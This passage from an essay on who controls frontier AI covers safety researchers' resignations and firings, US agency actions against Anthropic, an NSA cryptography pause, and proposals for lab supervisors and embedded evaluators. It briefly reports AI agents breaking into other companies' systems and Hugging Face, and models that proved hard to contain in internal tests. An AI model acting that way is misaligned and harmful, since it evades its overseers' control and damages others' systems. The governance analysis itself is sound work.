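In seven posts on X, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no competitor to be as careful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He also urged other researchers to consider calling for different conditions. Within five days the posts had 169 million views, about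 28 times as many as Leike's resignation, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned equity in OpenAI, which he had criticized just as harshly.

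He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he expected that pressure to race would eventually lead a company to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He also claimed that executives and senior researchers who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)).

Two of his former colleagues publicly supported parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Marks, who stressed that he was speaking for himself, wrote that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

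Amodei then said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him." Hubinger still led alignment science in late November, according to The New Voice of Ukraine. Anthropic evidently lets senior people say alarming things in public, which makes speaking out less risky for everyone who sees them do it, much as new freedoms spread in a liberalizing dictatorship.

But a company can tolerate debate and still decide everything itself. Coxon wanted companies to stop racing, and Amodei agreed with much of his diagnosis but published a plan to keep building. Amodei called for the industry to slow down after Hubinger's statement, so the public argument may have influenced him, but he was also responding to AI agents breaking into other companies' systems that summer. His call was at most a concession. President Trump dismissed such calls as a "hoax."

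### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

About three weeks after Coxon resigned, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, during its investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and had coined the term "pacing", which the July petition popularized.

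When The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on October 1, OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures and broken "the trust essential to our work." It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026)). On October 9 it said that a thorough investigation had uncovered a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" (The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026)). OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns or speaking out, but it did not publish details of the alleged misconduct.

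The researchers had given their side the day before, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They also posted the reasons the company had given each of them.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job; OpenAI gave no details and nothing in writing |
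| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations | He removed sensitive details, kept his managers informed and shared no company intellectual property |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive email by accident within minutes |

All three denied leaking information to The Information for a September article about how OpenAI's Astra model worked. They said the article had hurt their efforts to get companies to agree on limits on models that people cannot monitor. They had also heard a rumor about a shared board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

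OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. This suggests that their dealings with the evaluator were at least part of the case against them. METR declined to comment. Both accounts could be partly true. The three wrote that OpenAI was still developing its rules during the Hugging Face investigation, so they may have broken a policy that they believed allowed what they did. The written rules in force at the time and a record of what each person shared would settle the question, but neither is public.

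The dispute resembles one from April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks (The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner says the leak was a document about safety planning that he had sent to outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive material (Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *OpenAI #8*). Companies have real secrets, and a researcher cannot decide alone which to share. But safety staff need outsiders to check their work, so a vague rule about confidential information gives managers a reason to dismiss almost any of them.

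### Did the dismissals silence anyone?

The three researchers wrote that the way OpenAI handled their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next. These claims come from former employees who believe the company wronged them, although they presumably still have friends there. Frightened employees would be unlikely to complain publicly, so a lack of public complaints is weak evidence that nobody was afraid.

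Their fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI acted properly. Suppose an employee would lose $2 million in pay and equity if the company fired him, and he thinks calling an outside evaluator carries a 1 percent risk of that. The expected cost of the call is $20,000. If he then sees colleagues dismissed for reasons he can't identify and raises his estimate of the risk to 5 percent, the expected cost rises to $100,000, and the call brings him no personal benefit. Published rules could lower the risk again without OpenAI having to rehire anyone. The three asked for such rules in their letter.

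They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors less access. The company said it agreed with their recommendations and was finalizing contracts with outside assessors. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader told staff that OpenAI did not fire people for raising concerns. A signed contract giving assessors broad access would be better evidence than either statement.

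The researchers had addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, among others. The committee can stop a model's release, but its known powers do not include reinstating staff who might warn it that a release is dangerous. The letter closed with "OpenAI is nothing without its people," the slogan employees had used in their 2023 revolt to bring Altman back, but no comparable revolt followed.

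### Models that employees do not want to release

Seven weeks after the dismissals became public, staff were still talking to reporters, but anonymously. On November 24, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can*, reported that some of these models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Employees disagreed about whether anyone could fix this.

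The report has many sources for a story of this kind, but it does not show how many of the companies' thousands of employees share the view. People at both companies were still willing to take some risk to be heard. It is unclear from the report whether the October dismissals made OpenAI's staff prefer anonymity, because employees often speak anonymously about unreleased products anyway.

OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back a model, but that keeping a model internal did not make it safe. After Anthropic went public that month, Amodei promised not to speed up training and release until the company was confident enough in its models' safety.

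Faisal lists three options that staff were debating: keeping future frontier models for internal use, selling narrower products with limited access, or ending the training of more powerful models. In all three, the company would restrain itself without sharing power. Internal use could concentrate control further, because the company would have a model that nobody else could use or examine, and that could help build the next one.

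## Do governments split over AI in the same way?

The National Security Agency (NSA), the main US eavesdropping and code-breaking agency, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down, according to VandeHei (2026) in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. He compared this oversight to "a secret regulatory regime." The officials who control frontier AI belong to agencies with very different jobs, so they have plenty to disagree about. An observer familiar with dictatorships might look for softliners in the civilian departments and hardliners in the military and intelligence services.

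US agencies took different positions in 2026, but they did not divide along that line. The first federal order that pushed a frontier model off the market came from a civilian department.

### Which US agencies have a say?

| Body | Place in the government | Main means of influence over AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| White House | The president and his staff, including chief of staff Susie Wiles and cyber director Sean Cairncross | Executive orders, and authority over the departments |
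| Commerce Department | Civilian department under Howard Lutnick | Export controls, including limits on foreigners' use of a model |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Part of the Commerce Department | Testing models for dangerous abilities |
| Pentagon | Military department under Pete Hegseth | Buying models, or shutting a company out of military contracts |
| NSA | Part of the Pentagon, overseen also by the director of national intelligence | Technical review of models, and requests to companies |

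The work of civilian and security agencies overlaps. The Commerce Department restricts exports partly for national security. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Treasury, which normally deals with taxes and banks, led the government's response to Anthropic's Mythos model, largely because hackers might use it against the financial system.

Lutnick and Hegseth, who head these departments, also have less freedom to quarrel than one might expect from their titles, because they keep their posts only as long as the president wants them. Military rulers, by contrast, can often return to the barracks after a falling-out.

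### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

By early 2026 the US military was widely using Anthropic's model Claude, largely through software from the data company Palantir. But Anthropic would not drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters that the company should "cross the Rubicon" and let the department dictate the terms. The dispute ended a contract worth an estimated $200 million.

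Hegseth then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label is meant for suppliers whose products could expose government systems to spying or sabotage, and a company that receives it can lose business with other military contractors as well as with the Pentagon. The Pentagon issued two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts, so it could win one case and lose the other.

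In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March. She wrote that the Pentagon, in its own records, blamed Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press," and she called the punishment "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation." She struck the designation down in August.

The other designation rests on a 2018 law about government purchasing, and a federal appeals court in Washington heard that case. In April the court declined to suspend the designation because a suspension would force the military to keep dealing with an unwanted supplier during a major conflict. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court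 on October 13 to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. By then the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products.

The majority's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. Any developer that updates its models can influence them, so the Pentagon could make the same argument against OpenAI or Google if it had a dispute with them.

Neither court decided who should set limits on military AI. Judge Lin protected Anthropic from punishment for speaking in public, and the Pentagon cannot undo that protection by itself. But even a complete victory would only have let Anthropic keep refusing the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon could still have bought models from companies that accepted them, as it did from OpenAI and Google over the objections of some of their staff.

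Other officials treated Anthropic differently. On September 1, while the Pentagon was still defending its second designation in court, Lutnick said in an interview, "We trust Anthropic," according to *Lutnick* (Curi 2026). Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, had repaired the relationship over the summer in talks with Lutnick and Cairncross. The next day Lutnick introduced Brown to a room of G20 ministers, and Brown praised a post by President Trump about data centers.

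There is a documented difference between the two departments, but no documented quarrel. Lutnick said he trusted the company because "they've done what we asked." He and Hegseth may have agreed entirely that the government should set the terms, and differed only because Anthropic had satisfied one department and refused the other. A softliner in the original sense would have thought the government needed to give something up.

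Anthropic was also divided internally. Curi reported in October that its researchers had complicated the company's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

### Why did Commerce force Anthropic to withdraw two models?

A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, as Lawfare noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The same month, the Commerce Department kept two models off the market for more than two weeks.

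On June 9, Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards against hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, soon found a way around the safeguards. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about it, and they referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the models, and by evening Lutnick had barred foreign nationals from using them. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States, so Anthropic read the order as a ban on the models and withdrew both.

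Anthropic and the government describe the warning differently. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had no earlier sign that the government saw Fable as a threat, and that Commerce gave it 90 minutes. In *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, officials told Cai and Haslett (2026) that they had spent a frantic day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Both accounts could be true if officials spent much of that day talking to one another before they called the company. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's response to the flaw.

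Jassy's part is also in dispute. Sources familiar with Amazon said the flaw came up by chance on a call about something else. But Cai and Haslett cite a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the administration had asked for feedback. If so, officials had doubts about Fable before Jassy called and could have told Anthropic earlier.

This episode is hard to explain if civilian agencies are softliners. Bessent, Cairncross and Wiles met on the morning of June 12 to decide how to respond, and Lutnick imposed the controls. All four held civilian posts. Nolan describes growing unease in the national security agencies as Anthropic gave more companies access to Mythos, so those agencies may have pushed for action. Even if they did, Commerce was willing to use its power on their behalf.

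The officials may have preferred persuasion and turned to compulsion only when it failed. That would make them reluctant to use force, but it would not make them willing to share control, because in both approaches the government decided whether Anthropic could sell its model.

Lutnick also controlled the easing of the restrictions. On June 26 he announced that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" to let some companies and government agencies use Mythos (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30, after a review of the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The department could withdraw this concession to Anthropic the next time it found a flaw.

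Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Fable and Mythos are back* that the government had still not created transparent rules for future releases. In November the administration was refusing to release information about its early-access framework, according to The Information. Courts offer limited help because the 2018 law behind most US export controls exempts those controls from the ordinary rules under which judges review agencies' decisions. Anthropic could still have raised constitutional claims, as it did against the Pentagon, but it would have had fewer arguments.

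### The September accord

On September 29, Trump signed an accord at the White House with the leaders of several AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company's main promises were to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent outside auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the auditor's findings.

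The accord was voluntary, so a company that ignored it would not break a law, though it would lose the president's goodwill, which could be expensive. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, "almost like a constitution," but a constitution is legally binding. He told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

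The accord somewhat resembles a pact, since a small group of leaders negotiated it and each side gained something. The companies avoided a law for the time being, and the president could tell worried voters he had acted. But in a pact, rulers give up some power. Under the accord, auditors would report to the companies' own boards, and the main promises did not allow the auditors to stop a release.

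The accord's text did say that it might make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. Such a law would stop the companies from abandoning the audits on their own. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, also joined the meeting with the executives. Amodei said at the White House that how to address the risks was "still under discussion," which suggests that he did not think the accord settled the matter.

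Five days later, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force," a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent among its members. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists Michael, the Pentagon official who had fought Anthropic, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission.

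The task force reports to Trump and Wiles, so disagreements among its members will reach them. Trump promised that it would hear from consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, though they would not have a vote.

### The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

Cryptography protects bank transfers, private messages and state secrets by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Starting in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing center that their models were getting better at this mathematics faster than expected. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

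The NSA asked the three companies to pause. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two people familiar with the matter who said all three did. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, according to one of them, and Google's research nearly stopped in November. VandeHei was less certain that every company had complied.

On December 2 the NSA and several technology companies warned the public that at least one important form of encryption was weaker than people had believed. Bitcoin fell sharply. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found weaknesses. The companies said that these posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings and were limiting their customers'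 ability to look for similar flaws, but they did not announce a pause.

The NSA is considering going further, Reuters reports, with proposals that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and give the agency a first look at any significant finding. Some foreign cryptographers could then lose access to their own research. Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements or which agency would enforce them.

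The Commerce Department has traditionally guarded against the spread of American cryptography, so it would have reason to object if the NSA took over that job. But this is an inference from the two agencies' histories. The documented complaints come from AI researchers and cryptographers, who are frustrated that leading US companies have stopped work just when they might help find and fix weaknesses.

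Altman sided with the government, saying on a podcast that officials were right to make decisions like "who sees what when". In July he had trusted government because of its democratic processes, but those processes play very little part in an intelligence agency's private request.

The NSA may still have been right to ask. Publishing a method for breaking encryption before banks and hospitals can upgrade could do enormous harm, and VandeHei praised the government's approach as smart and proactive. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian expects the approach to fail because foreign companies will do the same research, and "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources estimated that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, at a time when some people thought Chinese models were only 90 days behind. The request could make sense for a few weeks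 while systems are upgraded but still be a bad permanent policy.

The United States also tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. Companies wanted to sell it abroad, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his own encryption code. Several judges agreed with him that code was a form of speech, and in 2000 the government relaxed most of its controls. Pressure from business and the courts did more to loosen the controls than any faction of officials acting alone.

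### Control by which agency, or control by more people?

| Episode | What officials wanted to decide | Who outside the executive branch and the companies gained a right to decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain designations | How the military may use a model | Courts, but only on whether the designations were lawful |
| June executive order | When the government sees a new model | Nobody |
| June export controls | Whether a model stays on sale | Nobody |
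| September accord | How companies check themselves | Nobody |
| Cryptography pause | What companies may research | Nobody |

The agencies wanted different things from the companies. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on what its models would do, Commerce wanted tighter safeguards before a release, and the NSA wanted less research into code-breaking. One agency could easily praise a company while another punished it, as happened to Anthropic in September. But each agency wanted the executive branch to make the final decision, and none of these measures gave Congress or the public a part in it.

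The NSA was the most cautious agency in December, but its proposals would also have let fewer people see or question the research. Clearances would have limited the work to people the government had approved.

Technical skill may matter more than caution or ideology. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the staff and expertise to test the best models and handle an encryption crisis. If he is right, civilian officials will tend to defer to the NSA even when the law gives them the decision, because they cannot check what it tells them. He thinks the agency's hidden role almost certainly influenced Trump's choice of Clayton to lead the task force.

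### Isn't disagreement normal in a democracy?

Agencies in a democracy often argue because they have different duties, so a disagreement between the Commerce Department and the Pentagon may mean only that both are doing their jobs. Public quarrels within authoritarian regimes are rarer and therefore more informative.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose one closed government in ten is about to open up, and 80 percent of those have public quarrels beforehand, compared with 10 percent of the rest. Seeing a quarrel then raises the chance of an opening from 10 percent to about 47 percent. Now suppose one government in ten is about to share control of AI, but quarrels are routine, so 95 percent of those governments have them, compared with 90 percent of the rest. Seeing a quarrel then raises the chance that a government will share control to only 10.5 percent.

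So the objection is correct about everyday disputes between agencies. A factional split takes place inside a group whose leader may be able to end it, and Trump could end a dispute between Lutnick and Hegseth by dismissing either of them. The separation of powers is different because it gives judges and legislators authority that the president cannot lawfully take away, so Lin did not need an ally in the Pentagon to rule against it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware likewise used their states' existing powers to obtain binding terms from OpenAI in 2025.

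Because outsiders have these routes, the theory of softliners is less useful in Washington than in Franco's Madrid.

The comparison may still apply to decisions that institutions outside the executive branch rarely see. Courts often defer to the executive on national security, and the NSA's review of unreleased models was largely hidden from the public. There, the executive branch is closer to a closed regime, and a dissenting official could make a real difference. He might ask Congress to give the testing center a veto that the president could not waive, or tell a congressional committee about a model that the White House had quietly blocked. Either would be the kind of appeal to outsiders that Przeworski considered critical.

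### China's ministries and security organs

China's courts and legislature cannot check the Communist Party in this way, so a split between its agencies would be more informative. But Chinese officials seldom argue in public, so outsiders often have to look for splits by comparing successive drafts of a rule. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which polices online content, proposed strict rules for generative AI that would have required companies to guarantee that their training data were true and accurate. The final version, published in July, required them only to take effective measures to improve the data, and it exempted models not offered to the public in China.

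The Cyberspace Administration had issued the draft alone, but six other bodies joined it in issuing the final rules. They included the ministries responsible for science and industry and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The economic ministries probably wanted looser rules, but companies and academics had also criticized the draft, and the police ministry joined in issuing the final version. Even if the ministries disagreed, they were arguing over how heavily to regulate companies. The looser rules were a concession that the authorities could reverse, and companies still had to pass a government security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public.

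Xi Jinping chairs the party commission that the Cyberspace Administration serves. If the administration disagreed with the economic ministries over AI, he could settle the matter himself, as Deng Xiaoping settled the leadership's split over the Tiananmen protests in 1989.

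## What would insiders need to force a binding share of control?

A leader who can settle every dispute alone, as Xi Jinping can in China, has no need to share power with the people who lose. Executives at AI companies are often in much the same position toward their staff. Przeworski's models, the historical transitions and the disputes at OpenAI and Google suggest five things that insiders would need to change this:

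1. They do work that the company cannot easily get from anyone else.
2. Enough of them act together that managers cannot dismiss or reassign them one at a time.
3. They have an outside ally with legal power over something the company wants.
4. They can expect to keep their income and careers after they act.
5. The terms they win stay in force even if the leaders change their minds.

The first two conditions give insiders leverage, but they may use it for something other than sharing control. OpenAI's employees met both in November 2023 and used their leverage to bring back a chief executive. The fourth affects how many people dare to join. The third and fifth do most to turn a concession into power-sharing. In 2025 state attorneys general got OpenAI to give its nonprofit's safety committee a veto over releases, without a strike or a mass resignation. Staff who have leverage but no ally like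 the attorneys general can probably get a promise, but the company can break it once the pressure is off.

Insiders also have to decide what to ask for while they still have leverage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's researchers could halt its work this year but not in later years. The company offers them either strict voluntary audits, which they value at 10 a year, or a narrower veto for an outside body, which they value at 6 a year and which the company could not cancel alone. Over five years, the veto would be worth 30. The audits would be worth 50 if the company kept them but only 10 if it dropped them after a year, so the researchers should choose the audits only if they expect them to last more than three years. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain some extensions of the vote in a similar way in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). Where the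 poor could threaten revolution only briefly, they had no reason to believe a promise of future redistribution, so rulers gave them a say in future decisions instead.

AI researchers may lose leverage as AI does more of their work, although it is better at some research tasks than at others. An agent that finishes most short tasks could not necessarily replace a researcher, because a project that takes months is more than a series of short tasks. But to survive a walkout, a company only has to keep its most important work going until it can hire replacements, and agents make that easier. Because AI's abilities are uneven, a few specialists may also gain leverage while most of their colleagues lose it, which would make it harder to assemble a large group.

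### DeepMind's negotiation with Google

The founders of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, spent years seeking terms that Google could not revoke. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had wanted an independent legal structure, possibly one that nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control the powerful AI they were researching. Google called off the talks that spring. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told staff on a video call that the talks had ended and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review their work.

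DeepMind's leaders were among the hardest people in the field to replace. Their laboratory had beaten the world's best Go players and made a major advance in predicting the shapes of proteins. But Google owned and funded the laboratory. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent group waived £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt that year. Researchers who left would have had to find money and computers elsewhere. The founders also had no outside ally with legal power. OpenAI needed two attorneys general not to object to its restructuring, whereas Google only wanted to keep what it already owned, so officials had no obvious opportunity to set conditions.

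DeepMind's founders probably had the most to bargain with before the sale, when they could still refuse it. According to a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine 1843, they obtained a signed agreement at that point that would put any artificial general intelligence they built under the control of an ethics board. The companies never published the board's membership. Such an agreement is also hard to enforce, because a parent company can usually replace any directors of a subsidiary who might try to sue it. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group and put Hassabis in charge of both, which increased his influence inside Google without giving anyone outside the company a right to make decisions.

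### A supervisor who can stop the work

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) proposes writing such a right into a contract. It calls for an independent team inside each frontier laboratory, with employee-level access, its own funding and the authority to halt certain actions. The team is called a supervisor, to distinguish it from an evaluator, who can examine and warn but cannot stop anything.

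A concern would go first to a named senior person in the laboratory, then to its board, and then to an independent outside body, with a time limit at each step. As a last resort, a member of the team could order a stop. This person would not report to the chief executive, and the laboratory could not dismiss them. The power would cover only a short, published list of actions, such as starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, or letting agents work outside a sandbox (an isolated test environment). The laboratories would pay into a common fund managed by the independent body, so that no laboratory paid its own supervisor.

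The proposal is modeled on bank supervision, in which officials can ask a question, then issue a warning, then give an order. This does not always work. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. The proposal therefore requires outsiders to review the supervisor's decisions not to act as well as its orders to stop.

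A contract would be enough to start with, but Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a laboratory could respond to an expensive stop by withdrawing, restructuring or moving the work abroad. They suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers refuse to deal with laboratories that have no supervisor. The power to stop training and releases would take effect only after a set number of laboratories had signed, so that the first to sign would not be bound while its rivals were free. They think only a law will hold in the long run. The exit clause would determine whether such a contract shared power at all, because a laboratory that could leave on 30 days' notice could withdraw its concession in a month.

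The paper is clearer about how a supervisor would work than about why a laboratory would accept one. For now, it recommends only that laboratories publish who can stop what, how long each new system took to build, and how long an independent team took to check it. A company could start doing this next week and stop the week after. The independent body does not exist yet. Three of the paper's four authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they have an interest in the record-keeping it recommends. Staff could press a laboratory to accept a supervisor, for instance if researchers it badly needed made a signed stop clause a condition of staying.

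An earlier proposal, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), concentrates on models that a company uses only internally, which a veto over releases would miss. It recommends an oversight board and a technical team to supervise such use. OpenAI dismissed one co-author, Mikita Balesni, in October 2026. The recommendations are addressed to companies, so a company that followed them would create its own overseers.

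### What can embedded evaluators do?

In September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic would pay Accenture for the work, although it thought pooled or government funding would be better.

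In October Anthropic gave similar access to METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that outsiders can check sensitive information the company cannot publish, then give the public their reasoned conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR sent six people and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

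But Anthropic can withhold the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know METR's conclusions and roughly what was removed, but they have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

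OpenAI named four AI research organizations as assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. Transluce agreed to six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

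| | Proposed supervisor | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's, with any limits published | Employee-like | Scoped, with a list of approved staff |
| Publication | A public record of every override | Its own conclusions, with redactions | Two reports, with redactions |
| Power to stop work | Yes, for listed actions | None announced | None announced |

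Several safety researchers thought OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but agreed that the terms fell short of the promise.

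The rules on talking to employees matter most for insiders who want an outside ally. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. These rules protect OpenAI from rumors, but they also mean that managers may learn that someone has talked. After the October dismissals, a worried employee could reasonably decide that talking to the evaluators is too risky.

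Evaluators can still help people who do have legal power. According to NPR, METR's report on Anthropic led to calls for new regulation of AI that builds its successors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear route for escalating concerns. But escalating a concern is of limited use if the person who receives it cannot stop anything. Apollo Research itself warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the evaluations might achieve little if their findings had little influence on companies' decisions.

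### Official channels for dissent

Some government agencies have procedures that let staff challenge a decision without resigning or going to the press. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how these procedures might work if the US government took over the development of highly capable AI. She distinguishes channels that only report a disagreement to leaders from those that try to resolve it, and prefers the second kind for technical disputes.

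Her main example is the Differing Professional Opinions process at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees US nuclear power plants. An employee who thinks the agency has made a mistake about safety can submit a written objection. A panel of three reviews it, ideally people with relevant expertise from outside the employee's chain of command. An employee who fears retaliation can stay anonymous and have a surrogate argue the case. The panel advises a senior manager, who makes the decision, and the employee can appeal to a higher official.

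The NRC's inspector Michael Peck used the process in 2013. He argued that the Diablo Canyon plant in California should shut down until its owner had shown that important equipment could survive earthquakes on newly studied faults. The agency reviewed his objection and disagreed, then rejected his appeal in 2014, and the plant kept running. The NRC may well have been right. The process entitled Peck to an answer but left the decision with the agency's leaders. An AI company that copied the procedure exactly would give its safety staff a fairer hearing but no share of control.

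The protection is also uncertain. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that agencies have occasionally retaliated against people who used dissent channels, even though most agencies formally forbid it. The federal office that handles whistleblower complaints has described legal protection for using them as "untested." She therefore also proposes that any technical employee should be able to halt a training run at once through a designated colleague, much as Toyota's assembly-line workers can stop production. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the project's board would decide whether to resume. US workers already have a much narrower right, upheld by the Supreme Court in 1980, to refuse a task that they reasonably fear could kill or seriously injure them. It protects the person who refuses but doesn't prevent the employer from carrying on without them.

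### What does California's whistleblower law protect?

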